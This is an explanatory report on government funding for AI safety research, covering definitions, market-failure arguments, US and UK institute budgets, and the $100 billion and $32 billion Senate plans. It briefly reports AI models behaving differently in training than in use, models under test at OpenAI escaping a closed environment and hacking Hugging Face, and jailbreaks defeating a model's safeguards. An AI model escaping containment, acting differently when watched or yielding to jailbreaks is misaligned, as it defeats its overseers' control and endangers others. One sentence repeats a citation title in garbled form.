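# Public funding proposals for large-scale AI safety research

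## What is public funding for AI safety research, and why might governments need to provide it?

Public funding for AI safety research is government money for research into preventing AI systems from causing serious harm, whether by accident, by misuse or by escaping human control. The research mostly concerns general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots and coding agents. Private companies build the most capable of these models. Funding proposals from legislators, commissions, economists and think tanks range from a few million dollars a year to more than 1% of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything an economy produces in a year.

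A sum in that range is hard to judge without knowing what research it would fund and whether a legislature has provided the money or someone has only requested it.

### What counts as safety research

One example of AI safety research is filtering the text used to train a model. If researchers remove passages about biological threats before training, the model is less likely to learn about them, and anyone who later tries to misuse it has less to extract. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a survey of the science for governments, cites recent work in which such filtering kept models from developing dangerous capabilities.

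Alignment is the part of AI safety research that tries to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers and users intend. Developers want a product that gives accurate and useful help, but they train the model on a mathematical objective, such as predicting the next word, that only partly matches this goal. Alignment researchers look for gaps between the two. Some of their experiments have shown that a model can behave one way during training and another way in use, though Bengio and colleagues caution that such laboratory behaviour may not carry over to real deployment.

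Misalignment differs from an ordinary malfunction. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, contrasts it with a 1991 case in which a timing error in a Patriot missile battery's software kept it from intercepting a Scud, and 28 American soldiers died in Dhahran (CNAS, 2026). The fault was in code that people had written. In July 2026, by contrast, AI models being tested at OpenAI broke out of a closed environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. *Preventing the Next Hugging Face Hack*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, points out that nobody at OpenAI had coded or ordered this, so there was no line of code to fix.

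AI trustworthiness research, a label common among US agencies and at the research organisation RAND, covers reliability, security, explainability, fairness and privacy as well as safety. For example, according to Brookings, in *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* (2025), the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, has tested face-recognition programs since 2017. Developers submit the programs voluntarily, and NIST ranks them by how accurately they identify people of different sex, age and racial background. This trustworthiness work has very little to do with a model escaping human control.

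The total for "safety" spending therefore depends on the label used, and can change several times over. One example is the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the computer science in American universities. For *Trust Issues*, the Federation of American Scientists hand-sorted a random sample of 500 grants from NSF's computing directorate for fiscal years 2018 to 2022, based on their titles and abstracts. In most years, between 10% and 15% of the AI money went mainly to trustworthiness research. Robustness and safety together took about 6%, explainability and fairness about 2% each, and privacy rose from under 1% to over 6%. Including grants with a secondary interest in trustworthiness raised the trustworthiness share to roughly 18%.

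NSF as a whole was spending nearly $800 million a year on AI research, including about $20 million on programs dedicated to trustworthiness. If the shares from the computing directorate held for the full $800 million, which is a stretch, about $48 million (6%) would go to "robustness and safety", between $80 million and $120 million to "trustworthy AI", and $144 million to "at least partly trustworthy AI". The total for this one agency could therefore be $20 million or about seven times that, depending on which research is counted. Even the 6% probably overstates the share of research aimed at preventing serious harm, because the category includes projects such as training an image-recognition model to ignore misleading patterns in its data.

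These numbers are rough. The analysts threw out many grants that matched the keyword search but had nothing to do with AI, so each year's percentages are based on fewer than 100 grants. The Federation of American Scientists itself warns that the sorting relied on individual judgment. The sample also ends just before ChatGPT was released.

### The routes public money takes

Research grants are the most familiar form of public funding. An agency invites proposals, picks some, and pays a university or another research group to do the work. The researchers get money before they have results, which suits exploratory projects, and the agency bears the risk that the projects produce nothing useful.

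A government can also employ the researchers itself. The US Commerce Department houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025. According to the Institute for Progress, a think tank, it had an operating budget of $15 million. Its British counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute, both tests advanced models and funds outside safety research. Brookings describes one such test, the US institute's evaluation of an upgraded version of Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, published in November 2024. Staff tried publicly available "jailbreaks", inputs designed to get past a model's safeguards, and obtained answers that the safeguards should have blocked. *Securing America's AI Future* (2025), a CNAS submission to the White House, lists neutrality, continuity and access to classified information as advantages that a government institute has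 over a university.

With a prize, the government names a result and pays whoever achieves it. An agency might offer $5 million for a method that reliably detects when a model is behaving well only because it is being tested. Failed attempts cost the taxpayer nothing, but competitors have to fund their own work up front, and someone must be able to tell whether an entry has succeeded. That is difficult in AI safety. Bengio and colleagues report that current tests don't reliably assess what models can do or how they tend to behave.

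The last route is to provide computing power. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so few outsiders can repeat a company's experiments or check its technical decisions. Bengio and colleagues estimate that this cost has grown about 3.5 times a year since 2020. A government can buy or borrow machines and give researchers time on them. The United States does this through the pilot of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, but according to CNAS, the pilot offers only a fraction of the computing power that leading companies have.

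### Authorization and appropriation

In the United States, Congress usually has to pass two kinds of law before a program has money to spend. An authorization permits the program and may set a spending ceiling, but it doesn't provide money. An appropriation provides the money an agency may spend in a given year.

In a hypothetical case, a senator proposes a Safe Machines Program and may ask for $80 million. Congress passes a law creating the program and authorizes $50 million for its first year, and newspapers report a $50 million program. Some months later, Congress writes the annual spending bill, in which the program competes with the agency's other work, and appropriates $10 million. The agency can now award $10 million in grants. It never had the other $40 million, so that money has not been cut. If the agency starts late, its researchers may have spent only $6 million by the end of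 the year.

Supporters of research funding have to persuade Congress first to authorize programs for this research and then to appropriate money for them, so Americans for Responsible Innovation asks for both. The steps do not always happen in that order. Brookings noted in March 2025 that the US AI Safety Institute was already operating on a temporary basis, without permanent authorization, and that Representative Jay Obernolte and others had tried in 2024 to establish and fund it through an appropriations bill.

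### The market-failure argument

Governments might need to fund AI safety research even though AI companies are among the best-funded firms in the world. The usual argument is that markets supply too little of this research even when every company acts sensibly in its own interest.

Economists call something a public good if one person's use leaves no less for others and nobody can keep others from using it. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to AI safety, whose benefits spread widely while the costs fall on whoever pays for the work. As an invented example, suppose a developer could spend $10 million to find a way to detect hidden aims in a model. The method would be worth $4 million to that developer, $3 million to each of five rivals and $20 million to the public. The total benefit would be $39 million, but the developer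 would lose $6 million, so it doesn't do the research. Its rivals make the same calculation, and each has reason to wait for another to pay, which economists call free-riding. A developer could keep its method secret, but then the public would lose most of the benefit and the rivals would have to pay for the same discovery again.

How far this goes depends on the kind of research. The case is strongest for exploratory work, where the costs come up front and much of the value spills over to others, and *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025)

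 gives these features as the standard reason for public research grants. Nobody yet knows how much of the safety research still to be done is of that sort and how much is steady improvement of known methods.

Another argument for public funding is that developers bear only part of the harm their systems cause. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a system that people use to make sexual images of others without their consent, where the victims suffer psychological and social harm that the developer doesn't pay for. Courts could in principle make developers pay compensation, but harms are hard to trace to a particular design choice, and responsibility is spread over model developers, application builders and users. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) similarly argues that firms deploying AI agents whose work no one has verified collect the gains without paying for the risk.

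Competition makes both problems worse. A company that holds back a model for two more months of testing may lose customers to a less careful rival. Bengio and colleagues see the same pressure between countries, which may hesitate to adopt safety measures that slow their own industries if they think others will not follow.

These problems call for different remedies. If developers don't pay for the harm they cause, a government can make them liable for it, and if they race each other, it can set rules that bind them all. Neither remedy requires a research budget. The most direct argument for public research money is the spillover of knowledge, since even a developer that paid for every accident it caused would have little reason to fund discoveries that mostly benefit others.

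The argument is based mainly on theory and on experience from other industries. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the previous edition of the survey, acknowledged a lack of direct studies of safety investment in the AI market.

### Why developers might pay anyway

Developers have reasons of their own to spend on safety. Businesses do not want to buy a model that invents facts or leaks data, and Brookings argues that rushing untrustworthy models to market scares customers away. The Federation of American Scientists, in *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies*, cites polling in which just 32% of Americans trust AI, and expects the lack of trust to slow adoption. A company that could offer something visibly more dependable should be able to charge for it. Safety work can also make a model more capable, as Blomquist and colleagues observe, and a developer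 will gladly pay for that part. (The same overlap means that a public safety grant may end up speeding AI development.)

Insurers could add to the pressure, since they lose money when their clients cause accidents. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* proposes making insurance compulsory for AI developers. If the insurer were a mutual, owned by the developers, they would in effect share the cost of safety research that none of them would fund alone. But this depends on a government mandate, and the proposal still treats public grants as essential.

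Competition may even increase safety investment in some parts of the market. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a supply chain in which one company provides a language model and several competing firms build products on it. Competition generally leads the product firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit. The model provider may still invest too little, because it does not receive the full value that its safety work creates for the other firms. This is a game-theoretic result, not a measurement, but it places the shortfall at the firms that train the models, where most proposals for safety research are aimed.

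Customer demand encourages safety best when the buyer would be harmed by a failure and can anticipate it. It does much less to protect a stranger who is attacked with the help of a model. Developers also partly share a reputation. Matheny, of RAND, warned in congressional testimony that the United States could lose its lead in AI after one major accident, much as nuclear accidents set back the acceptance of nuclear power. Preventing such an accident benefits every developer, including those that did nothing to help, so the free-rider problem applies here too.

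Public money would do little good if companies cut their own safety budgets in response. CSIS argues in its *Innovation Lightbulb* that public and private research complement each other, because governments pay for early-stage knowledge that firms then build on. Americans for Responsible Innovation points to biotechnology, where federal research funding raised the number of patents without crowding out private investment. It is unclear whether public funding for AI safety would have the same effect.

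### Yardsticks of scale

The proposals differ so much in size that it helps to compare them with US GDP. The International Monetary Fund's October forecast put US GDP for 2026 at $32.64 trillion, according to Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026). The most ambitious economic estimate is at least one percent of that, or about $326 billion a year.

| Yardstick | Amount | Compared with US GDP |
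|---|---|---|
| Capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft, 2026 | $725–740 billion | 2.2–2.3% |
| 1% of US GDP, 2026 | $326 billion | 1% |
| Federal non-defense AI research and development, fiscal 2025 | $3.3 billion | 0.01% |

The federal figure comes from CSIS, which writes that the government "invested" the money. That could mean either appropriations or actual spending. Safety research is a small part of that figure. A program at 1% of GDP would be about 100 times as large as all federal AI research outside the military.

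*Alphabet, Amazon outpace Meta in AI race during earnings bonanza* (Business Standard) reported in April 2026 that the companies planned to spend up to $725 billion. After the third-quarter results, *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ* (Finance.ua) cited a Financial Times count that could reach $740 billion. Most of the latest quarter's money went on chips and server sites, so these sums measure what the industry is building, not what it spends on research, let alone on safety. Amazon's plan, which *Big Tech Capex Scorecard* (Asianet Newsable) puts at $220 billion, equals about two-thirds of 1% of US GDP.

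## What do governments spend on AI safety research now?

The US government's AI safety institute has about $10 million a year, and its British counterpart has roughly eight times as much. Their budgets are the easiest public spending to identify because both bodies exist mainly to test advanced AI models and study their risks. Other agencies also fund safety research, but the money is usually part of a larger budget for AI or computer science and is hard to separate out.

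### The American institute

In March 2024 President Biden asked Congress for $65 million for the Commerce Department's AI work in fiscal 2025, which began in October 2024. About a week earlier, Congress had passed fiscal 2024 spending bills that included up to $10 million to establish the US AI Safety Institute at NIST. FedScoop's *From research to talent* reported both sums, but they are not directly comparable. The $65 million was for work to "safeguard, regulate, and promote AI" across the whole department, and the institute was only one part of that.

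The institute was renamed CAISI in 2025. By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, the name used in CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. It appears as CAISI in the budget documents for fiscal 2026 and 2027. A bill to establish the center in law passed the House Science Committee in June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

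For fiscal 2026, Congress directed "no less than" $55 million to NIST's AI research and measurement work, including "up to" $10 million for CAISI. This wording comes from the explanatory statement that accompanied the spending agreement, as quoted by Federal Budget IQ. NIST could therefore give CAISI only $6 million and still comply, as long as it spends at least $55 million on AI overall. U.S. House members (2026) omitted "up to" in a letter to the leaders of the appropriations committees, describing the $10 million as "allocated". Americans for Responsible Innovation wrote that the bill allots "up to $55 million", which misstates the minimum as a maximum.

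The Trump administration has asked for much more in fiscal 2027. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* puts CAISI's base at $11 million and requests another $16 million, for a total of $27 million. (*NIST Budget Update*, by two NIST officials (Gates and Szakal, 2026), gives $28 million, apparently because it counts the increase from the fiscal 2026 appropriation, while the submission counts it from a base already adjusted for inflation.) CAISI's is the only program increase in the request, which would cut NIST's total budget from $1.85 billion to $854 million. About two-thirds of that cut comes from dropping one-off projects that Congress had added.

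Most of the new money would go on testing. NIST assigns $11 million to rapid tests of American and foreign models and $5 million to research and published evaluations. It plans to add 34 positions and award only about $0.8 million of the increase as grants. CAISI would also do work that isn't safety research, such as assessing the state of AI progress, analysing Chinese models and promoting AI that "protects free speech and American values".

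| Fiscal year | Program | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | US AI Safety Institute | up to $10 million | Appropriated |
| 2025 | Commerce Department, all AI work | $65 million | Requested |
| 2025 | NIST, all AI work | $51 million | Appropriated |
| 2025 | NIST, all AI work | $38.2 million | Obligated |
| 2026 | NIST, all AI work | $56 million | Appropriated |
| 2026 | CAISI | up to $10 million | Appropriated |
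| 2027 | CAISI | $27 million | Requested |

An agency obligates money when it legally commits it, for example by signing a contract or awarding a grant. Obligations are a closer measure of spending than appropriations, though the cash may go out later. NIST obligated only 75% of its AI appropriation in fiscal 2025, compared with 97% for quantum technology and 98% for biotechnology. Staff departures and the institute's reorganisation may explain the gap, but slow hiring or late contracts would produce the same figures. NIST expected to obligate $70 million on AI in fiscal 2026, $14 million more than Congress appropriated for that year. The extra is probably mostly money left over from fiscal 2025.

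More money would not guarantee more public research. NIST aims to publish eight reports on frontier models in 2027 if Congress grants the increase, and four if it doesn't. But CAISI has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), a November Associated Press report that still gives the center's allocation as $10 million a year. CAISI also has no permanent director, and CNA, citing The Information, reported that the administration planned to move three of its senior officials to the White House. Unpublished tests may still help the government decide how to handle a dangerous model, but they do much less to support the spillover argument for public funding, since outside researchers can't check the results or build on them.

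### Grants from the National Science Foundation

CAISI does most of its work in-house, so research at American universities depends more on agencies such as NSF. NSF had not published an overview of its spending on trustworthy AI, so the Federation of American Scientists made its own estimates, including the 6% for robustness and safety.

The analysts searched NSF's award database for terms such as "machine learning" and "computer vision", which returned about 1,000 grants a year. They drew 100 of these at random and classified each by its main purpose. Besides the four trustworthiness categories, they used one for making AI more capable and another for applying existing AI to other fields, such as climate science.

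Many projects could fit several categories. If a new method performs better on a benchmark and is also easier to interpret, its main purpose might be capabilities, with explainability as a secondary aim. Counting such secondary aims produced the higher estimate of 18%. The analysts worked from titles and abstracts, so they classified what applicants said they would do. Applicants who know that NSF favors "trustworthy AI" have a reason to mention it in their abstracts.

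The trustworthiness share didn't clearly rise or fall over the five years, even though national strategies in 2016 and 2019 had already made trustworthiness a crucial aim of federal AI research. Privacy was the exception, although the Federation of American Scientists' summary puts its latest share at about 5%, not over 6%. The samples are so small that a few large awards could explain the difference between years.

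These shares describe grants that NSF had awarded, so they are closer to spending than to a request. But they end in fiscal 2022, and applying them to today's budget is risky. Kovac (2026) reported in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* that lawmakers at a July 2026 congressional hearing asked the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, about nearly $1 billion in held-up NSF grants and "very large discrepancies" between planned spending and actual allocations. If NSF is awarding less than planned, safety research may not have kept its old share.

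### The rest of the US government

Several other agencies work on AI safety, but the federal accounts don't show how much they spend on it. The National Science and Technology Council's *2020–2024 Progress Report* (2024) sorts federal AI research into nine strategies, one of which is to ensure the safety and security of AI systems. Its summary table has an X beside that strategy for 11 of the 21 agencies listed, including the military research agency DARPA, the Department of Homeland Security and NASA. An X means "some level of effort", which could be one small project or a program worth tens of millions of dollars.

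In the budget figures, agencies report research as "Core AI" when AI is its main purpose, and as "AI Crosscut" when AI is part of a project with another main purpose, such as robotics. Neither category separates safety research from other work. The National Science and Technology Council also leaves classified work and some smaller programs out of the figures, so a military project to test whether an AI system resists manipulation might not be counted.

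Safety spending can be just as hard to separate from other AI spending in budget requests. Biden's request for fiscal 2025 included $455 million for the Department of Energy to advance AI for science and to make AI safer and more secure. FedScoop reported that the money would pay for new AI models for energy and national security, training for researchers, and tools to test whether AI can produce information about nuclear, biological and chemical threats. Developing these tools is safety research, but there was no separate sum for it. Counting the full $455 million would make the department look like by far the largest funder of AI safety research in the country, but excluding it all would leave out the work on testing tools.

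### Britain

ABC News reported that CAISI's $10 million is about one-eighth of the UK AI Security Institute's annual budget, which implies a UK budget of about $80 million, or £60 million at October 2026 exchange rates. Because the comparison is rounded, the true figure could easily be a few million pounds higher or lower. The institute's actual spending may also differ from its budget.

In October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* announced an additional £120 million ($161 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*) for the institute's testing and research and for developing technical standards. The announcement gives no period for the money. If the institute received it all in one year, its budget would triple to about £180 million. If the money were spread evenly over three years, the extra £40 million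 a year would raise the budget by two-thirds, to about £100 million.

The institute also funds research elsewhere, including alignment research through its Alignment Project. If these grants come out of the institute's budget, adding them to the £60 million would count the same money twice.

Britain's total for "AI security" is several times larger than the new money for the institute. techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026), from the technology industry's trade association, puts it at more than £415 million. That sum consists of:

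- £165 million for a biosecurity initiative, including a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats
- £120 million for the AI Security Institute
- £70 million for a centre that will use AI to find weaknesses in the country's computer systems
- £60 million for a "Cyber Shield", which will use AI agents to defend against cyberattacks

Most of this money is for using AI to protect people, not for making AI itself safer. The two sometimes overlap, because better detection of a new pathogen would limit the damage if someone used a chatbot to help create one. But a biosecurity laboratory would be useful even if no AI system had ever given anyone dangerous advice, and its research won't help a developer stop a model from giving such advice. Counting all £415 million as AI safety research would overstate the new funding for that research by about three and a half times.

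The Budget also contained £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate and respond to incidents in which AI agents go rogue, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026). The unit is much closer to AI safety than the biosecurity laboratory is, but most of its work sounds like emergency response. Whether any of it counts as research will depend on how much the investigators publish about why the agents misbehaved.

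### The Genesis Mission and private donors

The Genesis Mission, a White House effort to promote American dominance in AI, shows how much more the US government is prepared to put into using AI than into AI safety research. The mission had no defined budget when the White House announced it in November 2025, but in July 2026 Kratsios told Congress that the government would spend $5 billion on AI in science. Kovac reported that this would pay for research awards, scientific datasets and research facilities. A project under the mission might, for example, use AI to search for new materials, which could be very valuable but wouldn't make the AI system any less likely to deceive its users.

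The $5 billion is a pledge, and the money will come from NSF, NASA and other agencies while overall federal research funding is set to fall, so some of it may be existing research money under a new name. Spread over five years, it would still come to $1 billion a year, about 100 times CAISI's annual allocation.

A single private grant can exceed the budget of a government institute. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Coefficient Giving, a foundation, gave $36 million to Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control. That is more than three times CAISI's annual allocation, although the grant may cover several years.

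Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. That total covers every cause, from global health to universities, not just AI safety research, and his projection depends on both Anthropic and OpenAI listing their shares. Stan also points out that if donors' wealth comes from AI companies, funding for independent scrutiny of those companies will rise and fall with their valuations. Public grants avoid that problem, though a government that wants its AI industry to win has its own conflicts of interest.

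### Why the totals differ

Two careful analysts could publish very different totals for public spending on AI safety research, even if they worked from the same documents.

Government spending is hard to total partly because CAISI employs its own scientists while NSF gives grants. A total of research grants would therefore omit most of CAISI's work, and a total of institute budgets would omit NSF. Institute budgets also cover administrators, rent and meetings about standards, and it isn't obvious how much of that to count. University grants normally include overheads, so excluding them from institute budgets would make the comparison unfair.

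Spending on computing power is harder to measure because a government may pay for it directly, borrow it from a company or give researchers time on a machine it already owns. Only direct payments are sure to appear as new spending. Biden's fiscal 2025 request included $30 million for the pilot of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, which researchers can use for many kinds of AI work. In Britain, OpenAI and Anthropic will give the new biosecurity laboratory up to £200 million in credits for using their models. Counting these credits, which taxpayers aren't funding, could make the laboratory's resources look three times as large. The Federation of American Scientists counted university computing clusters as capabilities research, though safety researchers might also use them.

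The largest differences between estimates come from definitions. For fiscal 2026, an analyst could report $10 million for CAISI or $56 million for all of NIST's AI work, and could describe either as what the agency spends on "safe and trustworthy AI". For the British Budget, the analyst could report £120 million or £415 million. Both larger figures are accurate, but they measure something other than government spending on AI safety research.

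### An estimate of public spending

A reasonable estimate is that the United States and Britain together spend between $90 million and $240 million a year on AI safety research. No government publishes this range, which comes from adding up spending that is clearly or plausibly on safety research. Several of the amounts depend on assumptions.

| Component | Annual amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | $11 million | NIST's figure for its existing base |
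| UK AI Security Institute | $80 million | Eight times CAISI's $10 million allocation |
| **Low estimate** | **about $90 million** | |
| NSF robustness and safety grants | $48 million | 6% of about $800 million |
| Rest of NIST's AI work | $45 million | Fiscal 2026 appropriation, minus CAISI |
| New money for the UK institute | $54 million | £120 million over an assumed three years |
| **High estimate** | **about $240 million** | |

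The low estimate counts only the two institutes. It treats all their work as safety research, which is slightly generous because both also study AI's general capabilities. The high estimate is much more generous. It applies NSF's old computing-directorate share to all of the agency's AI research, and counts NIST's work on measurement and standards, much of which concerns ordinary reliability. It also assumes that the British institute's $80 million includes none of the new money. If Britain spent all £120 million in one year, the high estimate for that year would be about $345 million.

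The true total could still be higher. The estimate leaves out military and classified research, the Energy Department's testing tools, and spending by public bodies that work on AI safety in Canada, the European Union, Japan and Singapore. Including these would probably not change the comparison with the largest proposals much. A program costing 1% of US GDP, or $326 billion a year, would be more than 1,300 times the high estimate. Even if the estimate covered only a tenth of public spending, the program would be over 100 times what governments spend now.

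## How much safety research was in the $100 billion and $32 billion plans for AI?

Neither Senator Chuck Schumer's $100 billion technology bill nor the Senate's $32 billion AI roadmap set aside a sum for AI safety research. Both would probably have funded some, since they covered AI research broadly and the roadmap mentioned the US AI Safety Institute. But their sponsors argued for the money mainly as a way to keep the United States ahead of China, and most of it would not have gone to safety research.

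### Schumer's $100 billion

In November 2019 Schumer, then the Senate's Democratic minority leader, described a "discussion draft" that would spend $100 billion over five years on emerging technologies. Thomas (2019) reported in *Schumer Floats Proposal for Major New Research-Funding Entity* that the money would pass through a new body attached to NSF and go to universities, companies and other government agencies. It would pay for basic research, test facilities and the training of young scientists. The average of $20 billion a year was about two and a half times NSF's whole annual budget at the time, which was $8.1 billion.

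The new body would fund quantum computing, robotics and 5G telecommunications as well as AI, but Axios' *A $100 billion proposal to boost U.S. AI funding* described the full $100 billion as money for AI. It is hard to tell how much this overstated AI's share, because the draft was still at an early stage.

Schumer's main argument was that China was outspending the United States on AI by three, four or five to one (Gould, 2019). According to Axios, the US government was putting roughly $1 billion a year into non-military AI research, so his ratio would imply Chinese spending of $3–5 billion a year if he meant the same kind of research. This was hard to check because totals for Chinese government funding were hard to find. But Axios found that the city of Shanghai alone planned to invest $15 billion over ten years, which makes the ratio plausible. Even if Schumer was right, the United States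 could have overtaken China for much less than $20 billion a year, unless most of the money went to the other technologies.

Schumer also argued that the government has to fund basic research because companies no longer do the kind that made Bell Laboratories famous. This resembles the spillover argument for public safety research, but he applied it to AI research in general. The dangers he described in the speech, such as China's surveillance of its own citizens, came from Russia and China, not from AI systems behaving in unintended ways.

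The draft became the Endless Frontier Act, which Schumer and three other lawmakers announced in May 2020. Ambrose (2020) reported in *Lawmakers Propose Dramatic Expansion of NSF to Boost US Technology* that the bill would give a new technology directorate at NSF a total of $100 billion, starting with $2 billion in the first year and rising to $35 billion in each of the last two. The directorate would cover ten technology areas, including "artificial intelligence and machine learning", advanced energy, biotechnology and disaster prevention.

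The bill also set minimum shares for different uses of the money:

- 35% for university technology centers
- 15% for NSF's existing science directorates
- 15% for scholarships and fellowships
- 10% for test facilities
- 5% for bringing research to market

Safety research had no share of its own. The closest provision allowed, but did not require, NSF to spend part of the science directorates' 15% on studying the "social and ethical consequences" of the ten technologies.

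The bill might have funded roughly $120 million of safety research a year, or 0.6% of its average annual budget. This estimate assumes that AI would have received an equal tenth of the money, which is $10 billion in total or $2 billion a year. It also assumes that 6% of the AI money would have gone to robustness and safety, the share that the Federation of American Scientists found in NSF's computing grants. The bill guaranteed neither share, but $120 million a year would have been a large increase for the field.

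The $100 billion was only a ceiling. Roll Call's *Bipartisan bill seeks to counter China on emerging technology with $100 billion* (2020) reported that the bill would "authorize" the money, so Congress would still have had to appropriate it. Congress never passed the bill in that form, but the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, a law on semiconductors and research that Schumer helped to design, did give NSF a technology directorate. According to the Atlantic Council, a think tank, appropriations for NSF, NIST and the Department of Energy have since fallen well short of the levels that the law authorized.

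### How the commission arrived at $32 billion

Schumer gave his 2019 speech at a conference of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress had created to advise it on AI. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired the commission and had given Schumer comments on the draft. The commission published its own plan in March 2021, in a 750-page final report.

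NSCAI's *Accelerating AI Innovation*, the summary of its chapter on research funding, called on the government to double non-defense AI research and development every year until it reached $32 billion in fiscal 2026. Counting back from that target gives the following path:

| Fiscal year | Non-defense AI research and development |
|---|---|
| 2021 | $1 billion |
| 2022 | $2 billion |
| 2023 | $4 billion |
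| 2024 | $8 billion |
| 2025 | $16 billion |
| 2026 | $32 billion |

The starting point for the doubling is approximate. The government had spent just under $1 billion in fiscal 2020, and the Trump administration had proposed $1.5 billion for 2021, which would have grown to $48 billion after five doublings. The doubling therefore shows how quickly the commission wanted spending to grow, but it doesn't explain why growth should stop at $32 billion.

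The commission chose that level to bring federal spending on AI research close to federal spending on biomedical research, and noted that the National Institutes of Health's budget had reached $41 billion in 2020. The comparison reflects a judgment of AI's importance, not an estimate of how many good research projects needed funding or what they would cost.

The commission had other reasons to want more public money. It believed China's government was directing the country's AI progress, while American research depended on the commercial plans of a few companies in a few regions. Those companies concentrated on machine learning, so other approaches to AI got less attention. They also bought most of the startups that might have competed with them, and high salaries drew researchers out of universities. NSCAI's *Final Report Executive Summary* justified more public funding in terms of security,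 prosperity and democracy, and warned that small adjustments to research budgets would not be enough.

The commission also wanted the government to spend at least 1% of GDP on research and development. This target covered research in every scientific field, unlike the economic estimates of 1% of GDP or more for reducing AI risk. The $32 billion for AI would be about 0.1% of US GDP in 2026.

The commission's report did discuss safety. According to HSToday, the commission urged the government to build confidence in AI by "ensuring that its AI systems are robust and reliable". This recommendation is about the government's own systems. For example, an army that uses AI to identify vehicles needs to know that the system won't mistake a bus for a tank in bad weather. Research into that problem is at least AI trustworthiness research, and some of it would also help with more general models. But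 a government can make its own systems reliable without doing much about a private company's model that helps someone build a weapon.

Some of the $32 billion could have gone to safety research. The commission wanted to give priority to areas that private investors neglect, and under the market-failure argument, safety research would be one of them. However, the commission reserved no share for safety in its funding summary, which named the agencies that should receive more money.

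### What the Senate roadmap would have funded

Schumer, by then majority leader, took up the commission's figure in May 2024. He, Mike Rounds, Martin Heinrich and Todd Young published the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group's *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a policy roadmap that followed nine private forums with more than 150 experts. They encouraged Congress to reach "at least $32 billion per year for (non-defense) AI innovation" as soon as possible. To close the gap with current spending, they proposed emergency appropriations, which Congress can pass outside the normal annual budget.

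(SecurityWeek's *Senators Urge $32 Billion in Emergency Spending on AI* spread the $32 billion over three years, which would make the annual figure about $11 billion. The roadmap itself clearly says "per year".)

The senators listed twelve priorities for the money. The second column of the table is a judgment based on their short descriptions.

| Priority | AI safety research? |
|---|---|
| Research across government agencies, including "trustworthy AI" | Partly |
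| Programs in the CHIPS and Science Act that Congress had not fully funded | Little or none |
| Research on advanced AI chips | No |
| The National AI Research Resource and National AI Research Institutes | Possibly, depending on the projects |
| "Grand challenge" programs for ambitious technical goals | Possibly, through work on secure software |
| NIST's AI testing, the US AI Safety Institute and NIST's buildings | Partly |
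| Technology and staff for enforcing export controls | No |
| AI and robotics | Little or none |
| A test facility for discovering new materials with AI | No |
| AI readiness and cybersecurity for elections | No |
| Modernizing government services | No |
| AI in critical infrastructure, such as transport | Little or none |

None of the twelve items had its own sum. The clearest case of safety research was the work of the AI Safety Institute, but the senators put it in the same item as a backlog of repairs to NIST's buildings, so Congress could have funded that item generously and spent most of the money on repairs. The "trustworthy AI" topics were transparency, explainability, privacy, interoperability and security. Explainability research might reveal that a model has hidden aims, but interoperability mostly means getting different systems to work together.

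The list also included money for laws that Congress had passed but not fully funded, such as the CHIPS and Science Act's provisions for NSF's technology directorate. The $100 billion and $32 billion plans therefore overlap, so adding them together would count some programs twice.

The senators put some of the work most relevant to catastrophic risks on a separate defense list, outside the $32 billion. This list included tools for testing whether AI models could help with nuclear weapons, assessments of AI-assisted chemical and biological threats, and safeguards against the synthesis of dangerous pathogens. It also covered weapons, logistics and military computing, again without separate sums. Schumer said defense spending would probably be about as large as the non-defense part, according to *Senate AI Blueprint Proposes ‘Emergency’ R&D Surge* (Ambrose, 2024).

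The most direct call for safety research was in a separate chapter on safeguarding against AI risks, where the senators encouraged committees to write legislation to advance research that addresses "the risks posed by various AI system capabilities". *US Senate AI Working Group Releases Policy Roadmap* (Miller, Lennett and Hendrix, 2024) therefore listed it as a proposal for new legislation, not as a funding priority.

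The forums help explain how the spending target and safety research became separated. At the forum on innovation, everyone agreed that the government should spend at least as much on AI research as the commission had recommended. Participants included the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and Max Tegmark, whose Future of Life Institute campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. Participants at a later forum on AI risks, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, disagreed about how likely a catastrophe was but agreed that more research was needed. The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group recorded no figure for that research.

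In *The Schumer Report on AI (RTFB)*, the blogger thezvi suspected that the senators had simply taken the commission's number and attached a list of things they wanted. On this reading, chip research could have absorbed most of the $32 billion. thezvi still thought the plan was rather good for safety by the standards of government spending proposals, because it supported NIST and made trustworthy AI part of its first priority.

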